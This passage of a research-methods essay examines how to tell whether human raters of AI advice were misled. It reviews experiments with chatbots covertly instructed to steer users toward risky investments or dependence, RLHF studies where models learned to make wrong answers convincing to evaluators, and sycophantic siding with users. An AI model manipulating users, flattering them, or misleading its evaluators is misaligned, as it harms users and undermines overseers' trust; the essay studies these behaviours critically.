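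Participants who used DISARM already knew much of what the debriefing contained, and their ratings of accuracy, balance and bias changed less than the other group's. In their written comments, they more often said the reveal had confirmed a suspicion, while the others more often described learning something new. We would expect this pattern if withdrawal depends on new information, but it differs from the result for the warned book shoppers. DISARM pointed to particular phrases and explained them, which may have informed people better than a label did. However, the DISARM group's ratings were already low, so they had less room to fall. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how much the reveal changed their ratings of helpfulness or their plans to act.

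Explaining the system's aim late seems to be less effective than explaining it early. Even after the reveal, the ordinary chat group rated the advice more favorably on all five scales than the DISARM group had before the reveal. They may have held on to a first impression after learning that its source was unreliable, which psychologists call perseverance. But the two groups had not read the same advice. DISARM users could challenge the chatbot once they saw a flag, and it was instructed to back off when a user resisted, so their conversations will have gone differently.

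### The questions nobody asked again

Smith and colleagues measured beliefs before the reveal but not after it, so we don't know whether the people who had moved 15 points towards the chatbot's view moved back. This matters because it is easier to lower our opinion of a source than to give up what we learned from it. Someone might decide that the chatbot's investing advice was biased and inaccurate, and still be a little more convinced than before that risky investments pay off.

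The chatbot's design came from an earlier experiment in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,035 people asked GPT‑4o for everyday advice. That experiment also ended with a reveal, which the researchers describe as a safeguard for participants. They then asked one question, about how strongly people agreed that the hidden aim "is morally wrong", but did not publish the answers. They did not ask participants to rate their beliefs or the chatbot again.

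Even if the answers were published, that question could not replace a second rating, because a participant's opinion of the aim doesn't determine their opinion of the advice. For example, a participant can condemn the aim of making lonely people dependent on a chatbot and still believe that talking to one helps with loneliness.

Not asking for a second rating was a missed opportunity because the study's design was unusually well suited to one. Shen and colleagues gave some chatbots a harmful aim and others a beneficial one, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping, but otherwise kept the instructions to manipulate the same. Asking people to rate the chatbots again after learning their aims would have shown whether people object to all hidden steering or only to steering that hurts them. They would be objecting to the manipulation itself if they withdrew approval equally often in both cases,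 and to the harmful aim if they withdrew it only after learning of one.

A smaller study suggests that people would disagree about this. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk for a month with Day, a companion chatbot that had a hidden goal for each conversation. The researchers revealed the goals in interviews at the end. Some participants found this empowering, while others were disenchanted. Both groups had used the same chatbot and heard the same kind of explanation, so what they learned can't by itself explain why they reacted differently.

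### Why ratings fell and most books stayed

After the reveal, people thought less of the advice, but most book buyers kept their books. Some of this contrast comes from the units. A fall of 5.2 percentage points in the share of people who keep a book is about 0.1 standard deviations. In Smith and colleagues' ordinary chat group, accuracy ratings fell by about 0.6 standard deviations, and plans to act on the advice fell by 0.3. The effect seems to be smaller when the question is more like a decision, but two experiments are too few to establish a trend.

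The studies also measured different things. Nobody asked the book shoppers to rate the chatbot again after the debriefing. A shopper could think badly of the chatbot for its sales tactics and still keep the novel, and the buyer of an unsuitable television could return it without blaming the advice. I expect that ratings of the chatbot would have fallen much further than the keep rate, and a second survey question would have been enough to check.

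Stakes may matter too. Changing a number on a form has no consequences for participants, and after reading about manipulation they may feel that the researchers expect a lower score. The book shoppers were choosing what they would actually receive, though the amounts were tiny. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when Salvi and colleagues offered two dollars for the book instead of one, which suggests that most people who kept the book valued it at only one to two dollars. If so, the debriefing must have lowered its value by less than a dollar for most of them.

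A more important difference is that only one chatbot had a harmful aim. When we learn that a chatbot has been steering us towards financial risk or dependence, we have good reason to suspect its advice. The book chatbot was promoting a title the software had picked at random from five good matches for the shopper's request. On average, sponsored books suited people as well as the others did, and one time in five the sponsored book was the best match. A shopper who learned about the sponsorship should have discounted the chatbot's enthusiasm, but had no reason to think the book was worse than it looked in the catalogue. Real advertising might be more harmful, if advertisers pay most to promote the products that sell worst on their merits.

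Salvi and colleagues favour the explanation that people really liked their books. Participants in every condition were about equally confident that their choice suited them, and equally likely to say they would read it within a month. This explanation is plausible, and the persuasion may even have helped people like their books by giving them reasons to look forward to something they would have passed over. But none of them had read the book yet, so when they were asked again, they had learned more about the chatbot and nothing more about the book. Asking a third time, after they had read it, would show whether their enthusiasm was justified.

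Finally, people tend to become attached to a choice they have made, and giving up the book would have meant admitting that the first decision was a mistake, which could have reduced withdrawals in every condition. To measure this effect, researchers could give the full explanation to a new group who had made no earlier choice, and ask how many would take the recommended book over a dollar. If far fewer than 84% of those who would have chosen the book without the explanation still took it, attachment would be part of the reason people kept the book in the original study. Estimating how many would have chosen it without the explanation would require randomly assigning people to receive the explanation or not, because the same person can't make a first choice under both conditions.

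The dollar offer also limits what the experiment can detect, because it doesn't test whether shoppers would rather have one of the books the chatbot steered them away from. Suppose a shopper values the sponsored thriller at $1.50 and learns that the chatbot undersold a mystery she would have valued at $1.80. She now wishes she had picked the mystery, but she still prefers the thriller to a dollar, so she keeps it and counts as an informed endorser. An offer to swap the thriller for any of the other four books would have revealed her preference.

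### Bad aims and good advice

Revealing the system's aim doesn't tell the rater whether its advice was bad. Suppose someone asks how to manage their savings, and a chatbot with a hidden aim of promoting risk tells them to pay off their credit card and then put everything else into a single volatile stock. The first suggestion is sound and the second is reckless. After learning about the aim, the person knows to trust the chatbot less but still can't tell which suggestion to ignore. They may reject both, or follow both because they seemed sensible at the time.

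The withdrawal rate can't make this distinction either. Suppose raters approve 100 responses from such a chatbot, half of which contain good advice, and withdraw 40 approvals after learning its aim. The withdrawal rate is 40% whether all 40 responses were bad or 20 were bad and 20 were good. The disclosure helped the raters a great deal in the first case, but in the second they did no better than if they had chosen at random.

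Learning the aim doesn't show a rater whether the chatbot's tactics worked on them, either. Shen and colleagues scored their conversations on nine existing measures of manipulation, persuasion or honesty, and compared the scores with how much participants' beliefs had changed. Eight of the measures had no significant correlation with belief change, and the ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. So a participant who learns that a chatbot was trying to manipulate them may lower their rating of advice that never influenced them.

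Researchers could separate these effects by dividing participants into four groups before the second rating. One group would learn the chatbot's aim, another would learn how good the advice was, a third would learn both, and the last would simply answer again, to show how many people change their answers without new information. If the group that learned only the aim withdrew approval from good and bad advice alike, the researchers would know they were measuring distrust of the source. For books, neutral descriptions of all five titles might be enough to inform people about quality. For savings, someone who understands personal finance would have to judge the advice.

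## Experts and answer keys in place of the informed rater

Most studies of misled raters compare the first rating with an answer key or an expert's verdict, and never collect a second rating. They count each approved response that is wrong by that standard as having misled the rater. A key or expert used this way is an expert proxy, because it stands in for what the rater would say if informed.

The proxy replaces the second verdict $a(r, I+F)$, which nobody collected, with a verdict $k(r)$ that is the same for every rater. This substitution is harmless if the rater was judging by correctness, the key is right, and the rater would accept the key on seeing it. The proxy is also convenient because a researcher can apply a key to ratings that other people collected years ago.

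### Paying people to find errors

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of this kind. It used reading questions and programming problems to test whether RLHF makes a model better at getting wrong answers approved.

The model got two possible answers to each reading question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and chose one to argue for. An evaluator then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the whole passage on the screen. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, so few people could have read one properly in that time. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

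For the programming problems, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on inputs of their choice. The answer key was a set of unit tests, which check a program's output on particular inputs. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35, dropping those with very low accuracy, especially if they blindly agreed with the model. To evaluate programs, they hired 20 students and kept 10. They paid \$3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and \$1.50 for any other verdict. For programs, pay ranged from \$1 for a confident mistake to \$9 for a confident correct verdict.

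Evaluators reported how confident they were that the model was right, and anything above 50% counted as approval. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers they approved. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only for questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of the training reward | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after | Change in approvals per 100 answers | Estimated change in approved wrong answers per 100 |
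|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of earlier arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6 | +11 |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9 | +8 |
| Programs, the two easiest unit tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14 | +14 |

We estimated the last column, which is not in the paper, from the published changes in approvals and mistaken verdicts. An approved wrong answer counts as both an approval and a mistake. Wen and colleagues found that the models' accuracy barely changed. If it didn't change at all, the rise in approved wrong answers is half the sum of the rises in approvals and mistakes. On this estimate, nearly all the approvals that the models gained in training were for wrong answers, and in the first row, evaluators approved fewer correct answers than before.

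### A false-positive rate is not a withdrawal rate

The false-positive rate is a share of wrong answers and the withdrawal rate is a share of approvals, so the two measure different things even with a perfect answer key.

Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and raters approve all its answers. Its false-positive rate is 100%, but raters who saw the answer key would withdraw only 10% of their approvals. A second model answers 40 questions correctly, and raters approve all of those and 20 of the 60 wrong answers. Its false-positive rate is 33%, and raters who saw the key would also withdraw 33% of their approvals. A developer who chose the model with the lower false-positive rate would pick the second, which fools raters on 20 questions, while the first fools them on 10.

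The false-positive rate is still useful for comparing how convincing two models are when they are wrong, which is what Wen and colleagues wanted to do. To estimate how many approvals were mistaken, we also need to know how often each model was wrong.

### Why payment makes the proxy reasonable

Evaluators in this experiment earned half as much when they approved a wrong answer, so Tomas, who wanted encouragement about a weak essay, would have earned less by approving answers for their pleasant tone. The evaluators also had no personal stake in the questions, so agreement could not flatter them. We can be fairly confident that they were judging by correctness.

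The evaluators would probably have accepted the key too. For the reading questions, it came from people doing much the same task with more time, so it approximates what the evaluator would have concluded after reading the whole passage. For a program, the researchers could have shown the evaluator an input that produces the wrong output. One evaluator approved a program with complete confidence though it passed only 26.8% of the unit tests, and it is very unlikely that they would have stood by that approval after seeing the failures.

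The payments rewarded evaluators for overstating their confidence. An evaluator who thought a program was 51% likely to be correct could expect to earn about \$5.08 by claiming certainty, \$3.02 by claiming 75% confidence, and \$2 by choosing "unsure". Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged evaluators from choosing "unsure", and warn against reading the confidence ratings as probabilities. Some approvals must therefore have been guesses. An evaluator who guessed wrong would withdraw the approval on seeing the answer key, but that doesn't mean the model's argument fooled them.

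But guessing can't explain the rise. Someone choosing between two answers at random would approve half of the model's wrong ones. The evaluators approved slightly less than half before training and clearly more than half afterwards. Each reading question had only two answers, so when the model got a question wrong both before and after training, it defended the same wrong answer both times, but after training it invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

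Most evaluators, not just a gullible few, made more mistakes after the model had been trained (71% to 90% of them, depending on the task and reward). They also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

### The dispute over the training

The evidence about what caused the change is much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, examined the code and found that the model had been trained on reading questions it usually could not answer, because the software cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question.

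The reward model scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, without the passage. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model being trained learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. If a model can't find the answer and the reward model can't check it, training can improve little besides the argument.

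They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving both models the full passage. They also switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. (Their appendix gives 36% and 70% for the start and end of the run.)

The shortened passages may not fully explain the result. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, though it stayed close to chance. So either the newer model or the new prompts also made a difference, and they lacked the computing time to find out which.

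According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that they had made the reward model flawed on purpose, because real evaluators also work with limited information. They also argued that many companies shorten their training inputs, and that nobody had prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so.

This defence is only partly convincing. Real evaluators often can't check a long document, but the evaluators in this experiment at least had the passage in front of them, so the reward model had much less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. The paper also describes its training as standard practice and doesn't discuss either limitation. An appendix table leaves the passage out of the reward model's inputs, but it also leaves it out of the main model's inputs, so readers could not have worked out the problem from the table.

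The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF taught the model to mislead people, at least for the reading questions. The programming result is less clear because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that training. They did find that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

It doesn't change the evaluators' verdicts. People who had the passage, a reason to be accurate and three minutes still approved about two thirds of the wrong answers. The informed-endorsement test doesn't depend on whether a bug or a standard method produced the arguments, or on whether the model's mistake was an honest error or a deception.

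Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model is when it is wrong. If people still approved 70% of its wrong answers, raising accuracy from 50% to 72% would cut the number of approved wrong answers from 35 to about 20 in every 100 answers. People would be fooled less often because the better-trained model made fewer mistakes, even though they were no better at spotting them.

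### When the experts disagree

Researchers can check a program by running tests on it, but most of what people ask chatbots for has no answer key. In those cases, researchers turn to experts. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. The model answered each post with no particular role, as a close friend, and as a therapist.

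Two annotators with clinical training checked whether replies soothed the user, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the user's own view, for instance by agreeing that a sister was selfish. The friend's replies endorsed the user's view more than the therapist's did and offered fewer alternative views. Endorsement may do harm if it makes the user more certain of a one-sided account of a quarrel.

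Chi and colleagues then asked 94 people without clinical training to look for the same behaviours and rate the replies. The table shows how often a majority of these lay raters noticed a behaviour that both experts had marked, how often they correctly said it was absent, and how well the two experts agreed. On the agreement scale, 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

| Behaviour | Noticed when present | Correctly judged absent | Agreement between experts |
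|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 0.80 |
| Offering another view | 67% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Endorsing the user's view | 60% | 86% | 0.40 |

The lay raters missed 12 of the 30 endorsements that both experts had found. They also rated the friend's and therapist's replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. For three reasons, these results don't establish that the friendly replies fooled the raters.

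The experts often disagreed with each other about endorsement. The lay raters' average scores matched the experts' average about as closely as the experts matched each other (0.41 and 0.40), although averaging several people's scores makes agreement look better. Counting only the cases that both experts marked gives a firmer standard, but it hides how many cases were in dispute.

The rule for counting expert objections can change the result a great deal. Suppose raters approve 100 replies, and two experts each reject 20 of them, but both reject only 10 of the same replies. From the experts' verdicts alone, the proxy implies that the replies fooled raters 10% of the time if both experts must object, 20% if we ask only one expert, and 30% if either objection is enough.

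Another problem is that someone can notice endorsement without disapproving of it. Chi and colleagues point out that it can be right to agree with someone who has been treated unfairly. A rater who learned that a reply endorsed the user's view might well say that this was why they liked it.

Finally, the raters were judging replies to somebody else's troubles. The person who wrote the post may want different things from a reply than a stranger or a clinician does.

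### Experts with a different question in mind

Experts and lay raters can also disagree because researchers asked them different questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated AI answers to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The physicians scored accuracy, completeness and potential harm, among other qualities. The lay raters scored how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and how trustworthy they seemed. If a lay rater gives an answer 5 out of 5 for clarity and a physician gives it 2 for accuracy, both may be right. Of the lay ratings, only trust depends on facts that a physician could supply.

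*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) makes a similar comparison for advice to people whose abusers use technology against them, for example to track their phones. Experts judged 22 of the AI responses to be perfect, and participants rated those no differently from the imperfect ones. This is worrying because bad advice could put someone in danger. But participants were rating how confident they felt about following the advice and how difficult it seemed, and with so few responses the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

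Experts and other raters sometimes agree. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and general users both rated AI-written answers above answers by human therapists. If the therapists' ratings stand in for those of an informed user, they give no reason to think the general users were fooled. But both groups remained wary of relying on AI for therapy, so even the therapists' high ratings were not a recommendation to rely on it.

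Differences in values are harder to remove than differences in wording. A clinician may think a good reply should gently challenge the user, while the user mainly wants company. If we count the user's approval as a mistake, we replace the user's standard with the clinician's. Some raters don't want correctness at all, so even a perfect answer key is the wrong substitute for their informed judgment.

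Expert proxies can also miss people who were fooled. An answer key usually covers only facts about the subject, so every sequence in the number game would have passed, even though the chatbot misled players by how it chose the sequences.

### Online verdicts on personal conflicts

For personal advice, some researchers compare a model's response with the opinion of a crowd. Cheng and her team gave 11 language models 2,000 prompts based on posts from the Reddit community r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong (Stanford University, 2026). The consensus in every case was that the poster was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

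That is good evidence that the models are more lenient than Reddit, but much weaker evidence that a poster who welcomed the support would withdraw their approval if informed. The people who wrote the answer key for the reading questions had the same passage as the evaluators and more time to read it, whereas Reddit's commenters know less than the poster because they have only the poster's side of the story. They add an outsider's moral opinion, which a poster can hear and reject without misunderstanding any fact.

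In a letter to *Science*, quoted by Simanaitis (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the use of both highly rated online comments and expert responses as human baselines. Cheng's team agreed in their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use the same AI system as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They defended judgements from people with no stake in the conflict as one reasonable standard, and said that their results held up when they used paid online workers instead of Reddit. It is still unknown whether a poster's friends would have responded more like the models.

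Cheng's team measured how often models side with users, and strangers are a sensible comparison for that. To find out whether a poster was fooled, researchers would have to go back to the poster with new information, such as the other person's account of the argument.

### Showing raters the evidence and asking again

As a middle route between trusting the expert and waiting for the outcome, the researcher can give the rater a criticism of the response, or a relevant source, and ask for another verdict. This gives the rater some of the expert's knowledge but lets them decide what to make of it.

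The idea came from attempts to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues proposed having language models write critiques to help human evaluators. Wen and colleagues note that Saunders's team, unlike most later studies of AI assistance, tested the method on subtle, misleading errors. The later studies have mainly tested whether the help makes raters more accurate, rather than whether raters withdraw their approval, but the experiments contain useful warnings about what to show people.

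In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups. They focused mainly on 280 difficult sentences, on which the assistant's verdict was right only about 60% of the time.

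People working alone were right about 69.3% of the time on these sentences, and people who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was correct, but when it was wrong, people did worse than they would have alone, so there was no clear gain overall. Once raters had more practice, the quotations stopped helping, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate.

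This suggests that the informed-endorsement test should show raters the evidence rather than the expert's conclusion. A rater who changes their mind because an authority told them to may not have learned anything about the response. But each group in this experiment contained different people, so we can't tell how many individuals would have changed their verdicts.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 participants judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, discussed them with AI advisers built on GPT-4o, and judged them again. In some sessions two advisers argued opposite sides, and in others a single adviser argued for an answer the researchers had assigned at random. Debate raised participants' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

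That small change hides a lot of movement. The table covers the sessions in which a single adviser disagreed with the participant's first answer.

| Participant's first answer | Adviser's position | Sessions | Participants who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 83 | 74.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 140 | 50.7% |

A correct adviser persuaded three quarters of the people who disagreed, which is encouraging. But a wrong adviser persuaded half. In total, about 133 people switched, and 71 of them gave up a correct answer. If we had treated the adviser's case as a disclosure and counted every switch as a withdrawal, more than half of the withdrawals would have come from people who were right the first time. (The participants were judging claims rather than AI responses, but the danger is the same.)

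Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found much the same pattern with unfamiliar scientific topics and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who talked to a single adviser. The debate readers started out less accurate, so they had more room to improve, but they ended up more accurate.

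Even so, more than 40% of them were still wrong after hearing both sides. Debate is a safer form of disclosure than a single advocate, but we can't assume that someone who has read a debate is informed. Carro and colleagues also suggest that what people learn carries over to related questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this isn't yet evidence that learning carries over.

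Another approach is to have people judge critiques of an answer, then critiques of those critiques, in the hope that each step is easier than the last. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports a small gain from this. On one set of mathematics questions, people were right 53.1% of the time when they assessed a model's answers and 56.3% when they assessed critiques of those answers.

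Experts can be misled by a bad critique. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and could revise their ratings after seeing an AI system's assessments, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with only 44% of the planted errors. They revised 17% of their ratings after correct assessments and 21% after incorrect ones. An expert's verdict, like any other rating, may therefore come from somebody who lacks a relevant fact.

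### Checking the proxy on a sample

Researchers can use the key for the whole dataset and ask only a few raters again to check how well the key predicts what raters would say.

Suppose raters approve 1,000 responses and the key marks 300 of them wrong. The researchers pick 50 of these at random and show each rater the passage or the failing test that settles the question. If 40 of the 50 raters withdraw their approval, we would expect about 240 withdrawals among the 300. The researchers also pick 50 approved responses at random that the key marks correct and show those raters the relevant evidence. If 2 of the 50 withdraw their approval, that suggests another 28 withdrawals among the remaining 700. The estimated withdrawal rate is then about 27%, compared with 30% from the key alone.

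For an experiment like Wen and colleagues', the two figures would probably be close. For emotional support or personal advice, they could be very different, and the researchers would first have to decide what to show the rater, because a clinician's opinion of a reply is less conclusive than a failing test. In either case, the researchers should interview the raters who still approve once informed, to find out why the key didn't predict their verdict.

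## Telling a changed judgment from noise and reaction

If 40 of 50 raters withdraw their approval of a program after seeing it fail a test, the failure probably changed most of those verdicts. A withdrawal rate of 15% is harder to interpret, because people sometimes change their answers without learning anything new. A disclosure can also annoy them or hint at the answer the researcher wants. Some people also keep a verdict that the facts should have changed.

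### How often raters reverse without new facts

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One response in each pair drew on stored memories about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First preference | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
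| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The other 24 judgements include moves to "about the same" as well as reversals. Ten people is a tiny sample. They were judging answers to their own questions, so they probably knew what they wanted better than most paid annotators did, but about a third of their preferences disappeared within three days, including a quarter of the strong ones.

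Scores also vary when the same person rates nearly the same exchange twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 such pairs in PRISM, a public collection of ratings on a 100-point scale, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues think the first annotator had no real opinion, while the second may have noticed the answer's balance on one occasion and its evasiveness on the other. The second case is the bigger problem for the informed-endorsement test, because a disclosure could change the verdict just by drawing attention to one of two standards the rater already had.

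How stable a rater's answers are depends on the question. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that annotators gave highly stable answers about how similar two responses were when they saw the same pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. That question is narrower than which response is better.

A rater's judgments can also shift consistently in one direction. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator re-rated a set of images after six months. Agreement between the two rounds was moderate (a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and most disagreements were a single step on the scale. The researchers concluded that the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in the images and that the images weren't ambiguous. A disclosure study with a long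 delay would count this growing strictness as withdrawal. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's state also shifts during annotation, which could happen if people get tired or bored.

Random changes can produce a high withdrawal rate without changing the average approval rate. Suppose a rater judges 100 responses twice, with nothing disclosed between rounds. Each time, they have a 95% chance of approving each of 50 responses and a 50% chance of approving each of the others. They will approve about 72 responses in each round, but about 15 approvals will become disapprovals and about 15 disapprovals will become approvals. The withdrawal rate is therefore about 21%.

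### Defending a choice they never made

A rater's preference can be definite when they give it and still change days later. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if their choice was swapped seconds after they made it. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better response in 20 pairs from hh-rlhf. After half of these choices, a new page showed one response by itself, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to explain why. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the response they had rejected.

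The method comes from a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, who swapped photographs of faces after people had chosen the one they preferred. People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. Psychologists call the failure to notice "choice blindness". Wu's participants objected to 9% of swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. The table shows what they wrote.

| Explanation | Swaps | Share |
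|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Gave general praise that would fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case, a participant picked a response that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised this second response as specific and accurate.

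The results don't show that 91% of the preferences were empty. Over a third of the explanations fitted the original choice, so those people seem to have remembered what they liked, even though they didn't object. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Some people may have assumed that the website had a fault, and they had no second response on the page to compare. People clearly defended the wrong response only in the 42 explanations in the third row. Wu used language models to classify the explanations. Participants were not asked to choose again, so we don't know how many would have returned to their first choice.

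The result is still a reason to be careful when asking for a second rating. Telling a rater "You approved this response" may lead them to adopt the view that the disclosure is supposed to test. It would be safer to record the first verdict when the rater gives it, show the response again (or both responses, in a comparison), and repeat the question without mentioning the earlier answer. Raters' explanations also deserve less trust, because someone who says they withdrew approval because of the teacher's verdict may be making up a reason for a change they would have made anyway.

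A rater who will defend either of two responses may have no settled verdict to endorse or withdraw, in which case the first click records little more than what happened to stand out. This is a serious concern when raters choose between two unfamiliar paragraphs, but less so for a shopper who needed an 8K television before hearing any advice. According to Wu, people in an earlier experiment noticed a third to a half of the swaps when the answers concerned their own moral views, so firmer opinions do seem harder to swap unnoticed.

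Replacing the human raters with language models would introduce other problems. Wu had fifteen models choose between responses, then calmly told them they had preferred the one they had rejected. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. But the models could reread their own explanations. When Wu had them give only their choice, without an explanation, four became significantly more likely to accept the false claim, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

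Social pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly told the models which response they had chosen, but added that the other one was much better and that they should reconsider. The thirteen models with usable data gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. A model standing in for an informed rater might therefore withdraw its approval because the disclosure sounds like an objection. Newer models, which have overtaken all fifteen, may behave differently.

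Wu also trained two small reward models on hh-rlhf after reversing some of the labels. The average gap in reward between chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for one model and 33% for the other. At 10%, the usual measure of accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so a developer might not notice the errors. Reversing the labels of the closest pairs did far more damage than reversing the same number of clear ones. These results are a good reason to care about unstable ratings, but they don't show that choice blindness corrupts training data. In the human experiment, the software recorded each choice before the swap, so the label was correct however the participant later explained the choice.

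### Withdrawals by raters who were not fooled

Even raters with stable preferences can withdraw approval for the wrong reason. One is that the response turned out badly through bad luck.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Across seven such pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70.

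Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Even the 44 people who said outcomes shouldn't count gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 versus 0.96), so asking raters to ignore luck probably isn't enough.

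Neither experiment included people who rated the decision without learning the outcome, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from deaths lowering the rating and how much from successes raising it. The informed-endorsement test requires a comparison with ratings made without knowing the outcome, because its first rating comes before the outcome. In the larger experiment, the physician's average score after a death was still above zero. Counting every drop in score could therefore show much more outcome bias than counting only changes to disapproval.

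Baron and Hershey point out that if we don't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is some reason to think the decision was bad. Suppose a chatbot recommends a picnic, and it rains. If the chatbot had correctly said there was a 10% chance of rain, the rain is no reason to think worse of the advice. If it had promised a dry day, the rain is relevant to judging the advice.

Hindsight bias makes the picnic harder to judge. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff told people how a series of events had ended and asked what probability they would have given that ending if they hadn't known it. Their estimates were higher than those of people who hadn't been told. The picnickers who got wet may likewise feel that rain was always likely and that the chatbot should have warned them. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch found in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that hindsight bias and outcome bias affect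 people's evaluations of decisions independently. Printing the original forecast next to the second question might therefore reduce hindsight bias but not outcome bias.

Resentment at having been steered (reactance) may also make raters withdraw approval, as it may have done in the book-choice study. It is easy to confuse with distrust, which is a reasonable response to learning that an adviser had another motive. One way to separate the two is to show the same conversation and disclosure to onlookers, who have as much reason to distrust the chatbot but were not steered by it. If users withdraw approval much more often than onlookers, resentment is a plausible reason.

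Raters may also change their answer because they think the researcher expects them to. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, describe a theory in which people who are told that a memory is false may give it up, defend it, reject the correction, or comply. Compliance is more likely, on this theory, when the person correcting them has authority. In a study the paper cites, a participant accepted his father's word that a childhood balloon ride had never happened, but said, "I really still have images of the balloon." A rater who merely complies will count as having withdrawn approval even though they haven't changed their mind.

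### Approvals that outlast the facts

Other reactions keep the withdrawal rate too low. Many of Baron and Hershey's students said they had remembered their rating of an earlier version of a case and repeated it whatever the outcome. When Aiyer and colleagues gave each person only one version, the physician's ratings after success and after failure differed by 1.36 points, compared with 0.90 in the original 1988 study. The two studies differed in other ways, but repeated answers may have reduced the effect measured in the original. Raters could likewise repeat an earlier approval when they have good reason to withdraw it.

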